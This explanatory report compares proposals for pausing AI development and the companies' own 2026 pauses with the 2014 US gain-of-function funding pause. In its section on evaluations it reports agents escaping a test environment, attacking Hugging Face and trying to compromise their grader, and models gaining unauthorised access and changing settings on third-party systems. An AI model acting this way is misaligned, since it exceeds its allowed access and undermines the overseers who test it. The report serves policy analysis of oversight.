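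Other participants replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. One thought about 90 per cent of such progress depends on scale, so small groups could do little of it, though he offered no evidence for the figure. Another pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret. An author objected that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases.

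The worry about loopholes remains for research that needs little compute, such as the experiments of Anthropic's alignment agents. Nobody knows whether experiments like these could produce an important new training method. If they did, inspectors at the large sites would see it only if a researcher tried to scale it up there.

The same reader considered continued development the main danger. He put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98 per cent if the leading laboratories carry on roughly as they do now, and he would ban all new models while letting people use existing ones. On his estimate, inspection could not make the research sites acceptable. An author replied that this was reasonable. The scenario includes a shutdown branch, Plan S, which the team thinks might be better than Plan A.

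Tom Davidson, another critic, worries about what happens if the deal fails. Plan A would build a vast amount of compute and restrict its use by regulation. If the regulation broke down, companies could quickly turn the extra chips, which he calls "dry tinder", to automated AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theory paper about a pause between two leading AI powers, describes a related problem. If compute keeps growing while both sides honour a pause, a secret advance can reach the frozen frontier sooner. A project whose usable compute quadrupled during the pause would finish the same training run in a quarter of the time, even if its methods had not improved.

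AI 2040 answers that algorithms spread to hidden projects and chips don't, so growth through chips helps cheats less. This is a good reply about cheating during the deal, but Davidson is concerned about what happens to the declared chips after the deal. AI 2040 accepts that a variant which mainly restricts compute might address his point and be easier to enforce. A commenter who favours that variant thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Under it, safety researchers would have fewer chips and run smaller experiments, but with better algorithms.

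### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a pause of about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Three of the Berkeley researchers, economist Barry Eichengreen, statistician Will Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the proposal in a newspaper article that Mint published in English.

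Governments would halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which cannot efficiently perform some of the operations that training requires. The most restrictive kind has an approved model's architecture and parameters built into its circuits, so it cannot run any other model. Such chips already exist, but they are unattractive while companies replace their models every few months. A long pause would make them a better investment. Once enough inference-only chips were available, governments would retire the older training chips, and people could keep using existing AI systems.

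The chip supply chain makes a hardwired pause more practical than it sounds. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that governments could halt the production of new chips if necessary, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

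The older chips are the weaker point. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of them, and even the AI Futures Project's optimistic search leaves 1.5 per cent of them unaccounted for. A single computer training a small model could also escape notice. But the Berkeley authors estimate that going significantly beyond a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the evader would have to convince the world that all of them were doing ordinary inference.

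Their article covers safety research only in one sentence about research in general. They write that, with enough cooperation, it might be possible to build "internationally governed scientific preserves" where researchers could use training chips for declared, transparent work. The article does not specify who would run the preserves, how large they would be or what research would qualify. It also does not reserve them for safety research, so a physicist training a model of fusion plasma could apply too.

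Safety researchers would need the preserves under a hardwired pause more than they would need an exemption under a compute cap. A cap lets them retrain small models anywhere, but nobody can retrain a model of any size on a chip with fixed parameters. Even fixing a dangerous fault in an approved model would require new chips. People could still use old hardware until it was retired, and the article implies that small experiments on single computers would be hard to prevent. But as the training chips disappeared, a university laboratory testing a new alignment method would increasingly have to go to a preserve.

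Capping the number of chips in a preserve could limit the risk without anyone having to judge the purpose of the research. Ten thousand H100s could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in three and a half days, which would be enough for the planted-goal experiment. If the Berkeley estimate is right, the same chips could not get far beyond Astra with current methods. Managers would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved and find a way to replace broken chips after factories stopped making them.

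Knowledge would still spread from the preserves. "Transparent" work could mean open publication, as in Plan A, or access for participating governments only. Either way, a more efficient training method would help anyone who had kept old chips, and the Berkeley authors say cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms improve. They do not propose limits on publishing algorithms.

### What an inspector could see

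The two plans would give inspectors different things to check.

| | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data centres | Whether they run only approved models | Whether they contain only inference chips |
| Where training may happen | Licensed research centres, under a rising capability ceiling | Nowhere, except possibly in preserves |
| Use of AI systems for AI research | Only in research centres, with logs | No limit stated in the article |
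| Research results | Almost all public | "Transparent", without further detail |

Outside the preserves, the hardwired pause is easier to inspect than Plan A. An official who finds an inference-only chip does not need to know its owner's intentions, because the chip is of no practical use for training a new model. Plan A's ordinary centres use general-purpose chips that could run either training or inference, so inspectors have to monitor the workload continuously. However, the hardwired pause is less strict than Plan A in one respect, because a company could still use approved models on inference chips to look for better training methods.

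Inspectors at a research centre or a preserve would have training runs to examine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical design on MIRI's website, proposes tapping a data centre's network and checking randomly chosen records, so that inspectors could distinguish training from inference and confirm that only approved models were running. They could also rerun recorded work on their own equipment. Inspectors still could not tell from these checks whether a training run was meant to study deception or to build a better product, because the calculations might be identical.

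Human inspectors could be better at detecting product work labeled as safety research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier companies and read their internal messages, work logs and code. If a manager had told staff to describe a product run as safety research, those records would probably contain evidence of it. Inspectors would find no such evidence when sincere safety research also advances capabilities, as the development of RLHF did.

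## What the companies' own pauses of 2026 left running

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their own development twice in 2026, and no inspector read their work logs. Each company decided what to stop, what to leave running and when to start again, so any exemption for safety work was one it gave itself.

### Four pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in July, when about 1,200 of its agents got out of a closed environment during a test of how well they could attack software. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. In August OpenAI responded with its two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,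 said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and had engineers use AI models to secure its systems.

In September OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use (running code, browsing the web or operating other programs) for its most capable models. The company wrote on 30 November that it did this to make time for safety and security work, and that it put itself at a real disadvantage to its competitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The August pause had exempted evaluations, but the September pause stopped tests of the models OpenAI most needed to understand.

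Anthropic's first pause was narrower. On 31 August the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives scores. It kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

The second Anthropic pause became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. The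 Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one of them.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, evaluations |
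| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations, riskier training environments | Other development, product releases |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Safety and security work, less capable models |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research, sale of existing models |

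In the notes to his essay Amodei acknowledged that the smaller-scale research would make up part of the lost time, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The estimate that MIRI's drafters use, a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, gives a rough idea of how much. Six weeks at that rate multiplies efficiency by

$$3^{6/52} \approx 1.14.$$

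So a run that starts six weeks late with the latest methods could match one that was 14 per cent larger and started on time. Anthropic will probably gain less than that, because it moved researchers off the teams that find such methods.

Outsiders cannot confirm the delay. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic of Anthropic points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. He does believe something was postponed, because Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed a new base model "for more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic gave the reason as protecting the model's parameters from theft.

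### Evaluations that reached outside systems

The July accident matters for any exemption because it happened during a safety evaluation. Compute caps do not restrict evaluations, and MIRI's draft agreement would let officials exempt them. During the July evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. About 95 per cent of the escaped agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

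Other developers had similar trouble. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, the company disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cyber evaluations, and that one of them had obtained administrator rights and changed settings. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Google and Meta have also reported models doing unplanned or forbidden things in tests, though without significant consequences so far, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

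Anthropic at first told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked that letter back, according to a list of criticisms that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The cause affects how a regulator should write an exemption. A rule about how to set up tests would prevent most of the breaches if bad configuration explains them, but if the models' own tendencies do, each new generation will be more dangerous to test than the last, however carefully testers configure the network.

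A blanket exemption for evaluations would be too broad. Cyber evaluations are riskier than ordinary use because the tester gives a capable model tools and tells it to attack something. A multiple-choice test of biological knowledge or a test for sycophancy gives the model nothing to attack with. A regulator could base exemptions on what the model can reach during the test. Tests on a machine with no outside connection might need no permission, while tests that give a model tools and a network might need an outsider to inspect the closed environment first.

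A developer that pauses risky evaluations of a model stops learning about its dangers, so the pause makes most sense if the developer also stops using the model. OpenAI's September pause roughly did this by covering training and tool use as well. A company that suspended evaluations but kept using the same model for its own research would face the same risks with less information about them.

### Fourteen days, with safety work exempt

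Amodei's essay also contains a safety exemption that depends on the declared purpose of the research. After training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for recursive self-improvement, meaning research intended to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that he may lengthen, and argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

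Anthropic decides when a model is cleared and what counts as safety. Tech Trenches objects that the exemption sits on the line between capabilities work and safety work, and that the company draws that line itself. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls, but according to Tech Trenches he does not say that anyone checks the 14-day wait, records which jobs used the new model or publishes the record. The critic uses coding agents every day under a file of written rules, and one agent twice broke a rule he had written in capitals. He considers Anthropic's wait the same kind of rule, applied to a whole organisation.

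Suppose Anthropic clears a new model three days after training ends. The next morning, a safety researcher asks it to write a monitoring tool that reads reinforcement learning transcripts and flags attempts in which a model cheated to get its score. This request is exempt. That afternoon, an engineer asks the same model to rewrite the code that moves data between chips so that large training runs finish sooner. The wait forbids this request, and anyone who read both could tell them apart.

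A few days later the reinforcement learning team starts using the monitoring tool to throw out the attempts it flags. The next model learns from cleaner examples and improves more with the same compute, so the tool has raised training efficiency, the term $a(t)$. The safety researcher also wants to train fifty small models to test the tool, and asks the new model to speed up that training. The faster code would work just as well in the company's main training system. The new model has helped to build its successor twice within the 14 days, although nobody has lied about the purpose of their work.

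A rule about requests would not cover this. A rule about every effect on future capabilities would, but it might also forbid the monitoring tool, which is the kind of work the exemption is for. A rule about where the new model's output goes would work better. Code that the model writes during the wait could be used to monitor existing training runs, but it could not enter the systems that choose training data or train frontier models until the wait was over. Companies already track similar information, and Anthropic has published the share of its merged code that Claude writes. An auditor could check a log of which model produced each change and where the change went.

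It wouldn't stop a researcher from remembering an idea from the model's answer on a safety project while working on something else. It would also delay some useful monitoring by two weeks, which seems a small loss.

The wording also doesn't specify whether a model must "advance the frontier" relative to the company's earlier models or to the best model anywhere. Under the second reading, a laboratory in second place would rarely have to wait. The waiting period starts after training, so the rule would need to specify whether researchers may use a partly trained version before then.

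### Outsiders with badges

Amodei's plans already include outside evaluators who could check the wait. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises the three steps proposed in his first essay, of 12 September, as independent evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and international agreement that would include authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI said it would too. The evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do in large American banks. Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

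With that much access, an evaluator could look up which jobs had used a new model during its 14 days. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept the promise. He thinks they are doing good by letting evaluators in at all, and that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying.

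An earlier review illustrates the conflict. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on a project separate from the embedded evaluators, who started later. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

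Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, accepts that kind of leak for the sake of public scrutiny. Under Anthropic's approach the public has to trust the evaluator, so it matters who chooses the evaluator and whether the company can end the arrangement. There is also no penalty for breaking the 14-day wait. An evaluator could report a breach, but the company set the rule and could change it the next day.

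### What 60 to 90 days would do

Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He asked Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let a government agency extend it considerably. UA.News describes the proposed exceptions for safety work as narrow.

How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. Say research goes $s$ times as fast with the new model as with the best older one. During a wait of $w$ days the company keeps working with older models, and does in $w$ days what it could have done in $w/s$. The wait therefore sets capabilities research back by

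$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic's 14 days cost it fewer than five, and the legal wait would cost between 20 and 30. If the new model makes research four times as fast, the same waits cost about 10 days and between 45 and 68. (Both values of $s$ are invented. METR's factor of two compares whole periods of development, not one model with the next.) A wait is therefore a light burden while AI contributes little to AI research, and it bites harder as the automation that worries Amodei increases.

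A wait also limits how many generations of models can build on one another in a year. If each model must wait $w$ days before it helps develop the next, there can be at most $365/w$ generations a year, even if training took no time. That is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. Careless use of the safety exemption would weaken this limit more than it would shorten the delay. If half the forbidden work slipped through as safety research, the company would still lose about half as many days as it would under a strict wait. But the chain of generations would hardly slow, because each new model could start contributing to its successor as soon as the company cleared it.

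It would help Congress keep the exceptions narrow to distinguish safety research on a new model, such as testing it or looking for hidden goals, from safety research done with it, such as having it write code and propose experiments. Research on the model has to be exempt because the wait is meant to give people time to study it. Research done with the model, such as the work of the alignment agents that Anthropic has tested, can end up helping to develop its successor. Amodei's 14-day exemption covers both kinds. A law could exempt the study of a new model from the first day but prohibit using it for research of any kind for the first two or three months, when alignment agents would have to run on older models.

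Amodei's other proposals vary in how much they depend on a developer's purpose. He considers limiting the computing power that companies spend on increasing capabilities, which would require somebody to sort every job into capabilities or safety. He prefers to block the training or deployment of models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because regulators could then apply the rule without asking why a developer wants the model.

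### OpenAI's limit and the Institute for Progress's definition

OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Sam Altman and Brockman, who signed it, want limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the model. Brockman has said that one way of monitoring models, reading the reasoning they write out, may become less informative as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

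To measure capability OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of model IQ. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower perplexity is better. Laboratories calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged. A perplexity threshold could also miss much of what post-training adds, because it would mainly track improvements from pretraining. For example, raters preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger, although the larger model was almost certainly better at predicting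 ordinary text.

Under OpenAI's scheme, a safety team would have to show the same safeguards as anyone else to pass a threshold. OpenAI applies a similar idea to itself. Altman said in September that the company now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to increase a model's capabilities meaningfully, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. The requirement applies whatever the run is for. But OpenAI both writes and judges the case, and it did not name an enforcement body, timeline or numerical threshold in its November essay.

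The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, complains in its report on automated AI research that "pacing" is a vague word. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development, but the letter did not specify what that involved. IFP defines pacing as a shift of companies' staff and computing power into safety research, or into spreading existing capabilities by serving more customers and building applications. It recommends that governments encourage this shift once automated research crosses a risk threshold.

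This definition treats safety research as one of the uses companies can move resources to, so it needs no exemption. Anthropic's transfer of staff from pretraining to alignment would count as pacing, and so would Brockman's security sprint. The definition is also generous to companies, since selling more of an existing product would count. IFP accepts that AI might still improve much faster under pacing than it does today. But a company paid to move resources into safety has more reason to relabel its work than one that is merely allowed to do safety research. Regulators would have to check what the transferred staff then did, and people who move from pretraining to alignment keep their knowledge of pretraining.

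IFP wants any early policy to have little downside if the risks of automated research prove small. A legally required wait would meet that condition, because the loss, $w(1-1/s)$, is close to zero when new models add little. IFP also wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious companies, which is an argument against leaving the wait voluntary. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run.

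### Whether the pauses protect the leaders

Many critics think the companies are restraining their rivals more than themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to write its industry's rules for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued after the November essay that rules only companies with many lawyers can satisfy would let incumbents shut out newcomers. He added that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would control it. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion in a share sale can afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait, while a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for them with far less money.

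The timing encouraged suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei's essay followed eleven days later. The prospectus had already listed the delay as a risk to investors, and the essay presented it as an example for others. The shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day it was published, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of the rise may have come from funds that follow MSCI's indexes, which had to buy the stock at that day's close. In September, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* had already expressed doubt about self-regulation, citing Boeing's 737 Max as a precedent for its failure under competition. Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

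Anthropic's first answer is that it never promised to stop. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told CNBC. Its other answer is that restraint has set it back. Amodei maintains that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos models. thezvi, who is often critical of the company, agrees that several of its choices set the company back, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. Reed Albergotti, a technology editor who discussed Sacks's charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), also concluded that Amodei and his colleagues were sincere in their concern.

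The economist Alex Tabarrok defends Anthropic differently. Real regulatory capture, he argues, happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is public and the public is wary of the industry. His defence is weaker because Anthropic did not keep everything in public. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court under the draft to stop a model, and only if the model threatened, in the immediate future, to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Anthropic promised to revise the language on state law, and Amodei's November essay opposes broad federal preemption.

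Even if Amodei is sincere, his proposals would burden some companies more than others. The cost of testing and evaluators would fall hardest on small developers, though he would apply the law only to laboratories at or near the frontier. The wait would fall hardest on whoever is ahead, because only a significantly more capable model triggers it. A third-place laboratory whose new model merely caught up might be free to use it for research at once, while the leader had to wait 60 or 90 days to use its newest model. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of that length could wipe out most of a lead. The wait is therefore a poor way to protect an incumbent, at least within the United States, and Chinese developers would not have to wait at all.

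The companies could not simply agree to pause together. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output, which is illegal almost regardless of motive when restriction is its sole purpose. Existing laws that protect joint research give only partial cover. The firm thinks a court would look quite differently on companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. Until Congress or the government steps in, rival laboratories therefore face less legal risk in sharing safety research than in agreeing to pause. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on its own.

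## The 2014 US funding pause on gain-of-function research

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which experiments their pauses would stop. In October 2014 the US government paused some virus research more formally, with a published definition and officials who could grant exceptions. It withheld new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties, until it had a policy for deciding which ones to fund. Whether the definition covered an experiment depended on its expected result, which the researchers applying for funding were best placed to predict.

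### The ferret experiments and the 2012 halt

In 2011 two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do, so the experiments were evidence that the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic. They also produced versions, held in the two laboratories, that might already be closer to causing one.

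In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than 30 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and work with the viruses that already spread between ferrets, for 60 days. The halt lasted about a year, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Researchers could still test strains that emerged in nature. The scientists themselves set these limits and lifted them in January 2013.

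### Surveillance, vaccines and accidents

Supporters of the experiments want to know which changes make a virus dangerous before those changes appear in nature. Surveillance teams could then recognise a threatening strain early, and vaccine makers could start sooner. According to its minutes, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, heard in October 2014 that the work could help scientists detect new strains rapidly and eventually develop better treatments and vaccines (NSABB 2014).

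Critics doubted the benefits and feared accidents. One epidemiologist with 30 years' experience, whose letter appears in NSABB's *Combined Public Comment* (2014), called the rationale for such experiments on bird flu "weak at best". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told reporters that the government's pause was "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Earlier that year he and Alison Galvani had estimated that a high-containment laboratory had about a 0.2 per cent chance each year of infecting one of its own staff. For ten laboratories working for ten years, that gives

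$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{100} \approx 0.18,$$

or nearly one chance in five of at least one infection. Most such infections would go no further, but with a virus that spreads easily between people, one might be enough. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that scientists could get much of the same knowledge more safely, for instance by studying separate viral proteins or comparing strains from nature.

Accidents at government laboratories made this argument harder to dismiss. In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Officials cited that year's laboratory incidents as the reason for reassessing the risks when they announced the pause in October.

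### What the pause covered

On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) published a policy under which agencies would release no new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more able to cause disease in mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.

In November the U.S. Government (2014) answered frequently asked questions about the pause. Together, the two documents sort research as follows.

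| Work | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| New funding for experiments reasonably expected to enhance one of the three kinds of virus | Blocked, unless the head of the agency grants an exception |
| Such experiments already under way on a government contract | Stopped |
| Such experiments already under way on a grant, or paid for by others | A request to stop voluntarily |
| Surveillance, and tests of naturally occurring viruses | Allowed, unless the work is reasonably expected to enhance the virus |
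| Work on isolated genes that produces no infectious virus, and computer modelling | Allowed |

The exception required the head of the funding agency to determine in writing that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. A scientist seeking one first contacted the official who managed the grant. Agency staff then considered whether the pause applied to the experiment and, if so, whether the case was urgent enough to send to the head of the agency. MIRI's draft agreement sets no comparable standard for its exemptions.

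The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the pause as covering projects whose intent is to enhance a virus. The policy's wording is broader because it covers results a scientist can reasonably expect, even without wanting them. Fouchier and Kawaoka could have argued that they meant to warn the world about a pandemic, just as the developers of RLHF could honestly have said their aim was safety. That defence would not have helped them under the 2014 definition, because an official only had to consider what the virus would probably be able to do afterwards.

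Officials planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year. It took them more than three years, ending in December 2017 when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework.

### Projects stopped and released

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. It wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess whether the pause applied to their own work. The number changed as NIH discussed the experiments with them. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters that it had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

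About half of the stopped projects went ahead during the pause under exceptions for urgent need. The need was clearest for MERS, which was killing people in the Middle East and had no vaccine or proven treatment. Ordinary mice do not catch the virus, so testing drugs in mice requires changing either the mice or the virus. A virus adapted to make mice ill is more pathogenic in a mammal, so the pause's definition covers it even if it is no more dangerous to people.

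### EcoHealth's grant and the 2016 letters

The project that later drew the most attention did not need an exception to the pause, because NIH accepted that the pause's definition did not apply to it. In May 2014 NIH had awarded a five-year grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence" to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies diseases that pass from animals to people. NIH's *Notice of Award* (2014) set the first year's funding at $666,442. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China was a partner in all five years (NIH, 2022) and received about $600,000, according to Fox News.

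EcoHealth's team collected coronaviruses from bats and tried to find out which could infect people. A coronavirus enters a cell by attaching its spike protein to a receptor, a molecule on the cell's surface. To test a spike, the Wuhan scientists built chimeras, viruses that combine the spike of one virus with the rest (the "backbone") of another. They planned to test these on cells and on "humanised" mice, which carry the human version of the receptor. Daszak, EcoHealth's president, saw the work as protection against the next outbreak. In an April 2021 email made public the following year, Daszak (2022) wrote that coronaviruses were probably still spilling over into people in the region and that the research might help reduce that risk.

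EcoHealth filed its second annual progress report in May 2016. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that managed the grant, learned from the report that the Wuhan laboratory had already built two chimeras from SARS-like bat viruses. EcoHealth also planned to make chimeras based on the MERS virus.

On 28 May NIAID (2016) told EcoHealth that the grant "may include" research covered by the pause, and that it would not release the next year's money until the question was settled. It gave EcoHealth 15 days to provide its own "determination" of whether the work was covered, with a detailed explanation. If EcoHealth decided that the work was covered, it would have to redesign or drop the affected experiments and might have to renegotiate its budget, so it had a financial reason to decide otherwise.

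The White Coat Waste Project, a group that campaigns against government-funded animal experiments, obtained Daszak's reply under freedom of information law. He argued that the pause applied only to SARS, MERS and influenza viruses. The SARS-like chimeras used the backbone of a bat virus called WIV1, which differed from the SARS virus by about 10 per cent and had never been shown to infect people. He added that Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina had put the WIV1 spike on the SARS backbone and found that the resulting virus killed far fewer humanised mice than SARS did. He thought the bat spikes in the MERS chimeras were highly unlikely to attach to the human receptor because they differed so much from the MERS spike.

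Daszak promised that nobody would start the MERS experiments without NIAID's approval. But the two SARS-like chimeras dated from 24 September 2015, eleven months into the pause, and the laboratory had built them before anyone at NIAID asked whether the pause covered them.

He also offered a safeguard. If any chimera grew more than ten times as well as a reference virus, or grew more efficiently in cells from human airways, EcoHealth would stop experiments with it, inform NIAID and the responsible biosafety committee, and help decide what to do next. Virologists call a factor of ten "one log", so the growth limit was

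$$\log_{10}\frac{\text{growth of the new virus}}{\text{growth of the reference virus}} > 1.$$

Erik Stemmy, the NIAID official responsible for the grant, noticed that the letter promised to inform the wrong biosafety committee, the one in North Carolina, although the work was in Wuhan. Daszak explained that he had borrowed the wording from Baric to follow a precedent. He then asked Shi Zhengli, who led the work in Wuhan, whom her laboratory would notify. He understood that she would tell him straight away and that he could then tell NIAID.

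On 7 July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply. Its staff reasoned that the chimeras would contain only spike genes from distantly related bat viruses, and that published work had shown similar chimeras to be less pathogenic. They said they based such decisions on several sources, but primarily on their communication with EcoHealth. They accepted EcoHealth's tenfold growth limit but left out its other trigger, better growth in human airway cells.

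### The growth limit and the reference virus

NIAID had asked EcoHealth to compare the SARS-like chimeras with the natural SARS virus. The published experiments also used SARS as the comparison, because Baric's group had put a bat spike on the SARS backbone. The Wuhan group used the backbone of WIV1, which was milder than SARS in the published experiments. Evidence that a bat spike weakens SARS is of little use in predicting whether another spike would strengthen WIV1.

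NIAID's decision set its growth limit relative to the "parental backbone", which for the SARS-like chimeras was WIV1. Suppose, with invented figures, that in some tissue WIV1 reaches a level of 1, SARS reaches 1,000 and a chimera reaches 50. The chimera's level is 1.3 logs below that of SARS but 1.7 logs above that of WIV1, which exceeds the limit. An official could therefore approve the experiment because it was expected to produce a virus weaker than SARS, and the result could match that forecast yet breach a condition of the approval.

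The condition also changed from year to year. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), which set out the case against Daszak, traces the versions.

| Document | Reference virus | What EcoHealth had to do above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIAID's decision of July 2016, and the award of November 2016 | The parental backbone | Stop experiments with the virus and send the data |
| Award of May 2017 | None, because NIH left the condition out by mistake | Nothing stated |
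| Award of June 2018 | "Wild type strains" | Notify NIH immediately; further research might need a departmental review |

By 2018, the award no longer required EcoHealth to stop automatically, but the department maintains that the condition applied from the 2016 award until the original grant period ended in May 2019.

### The late report

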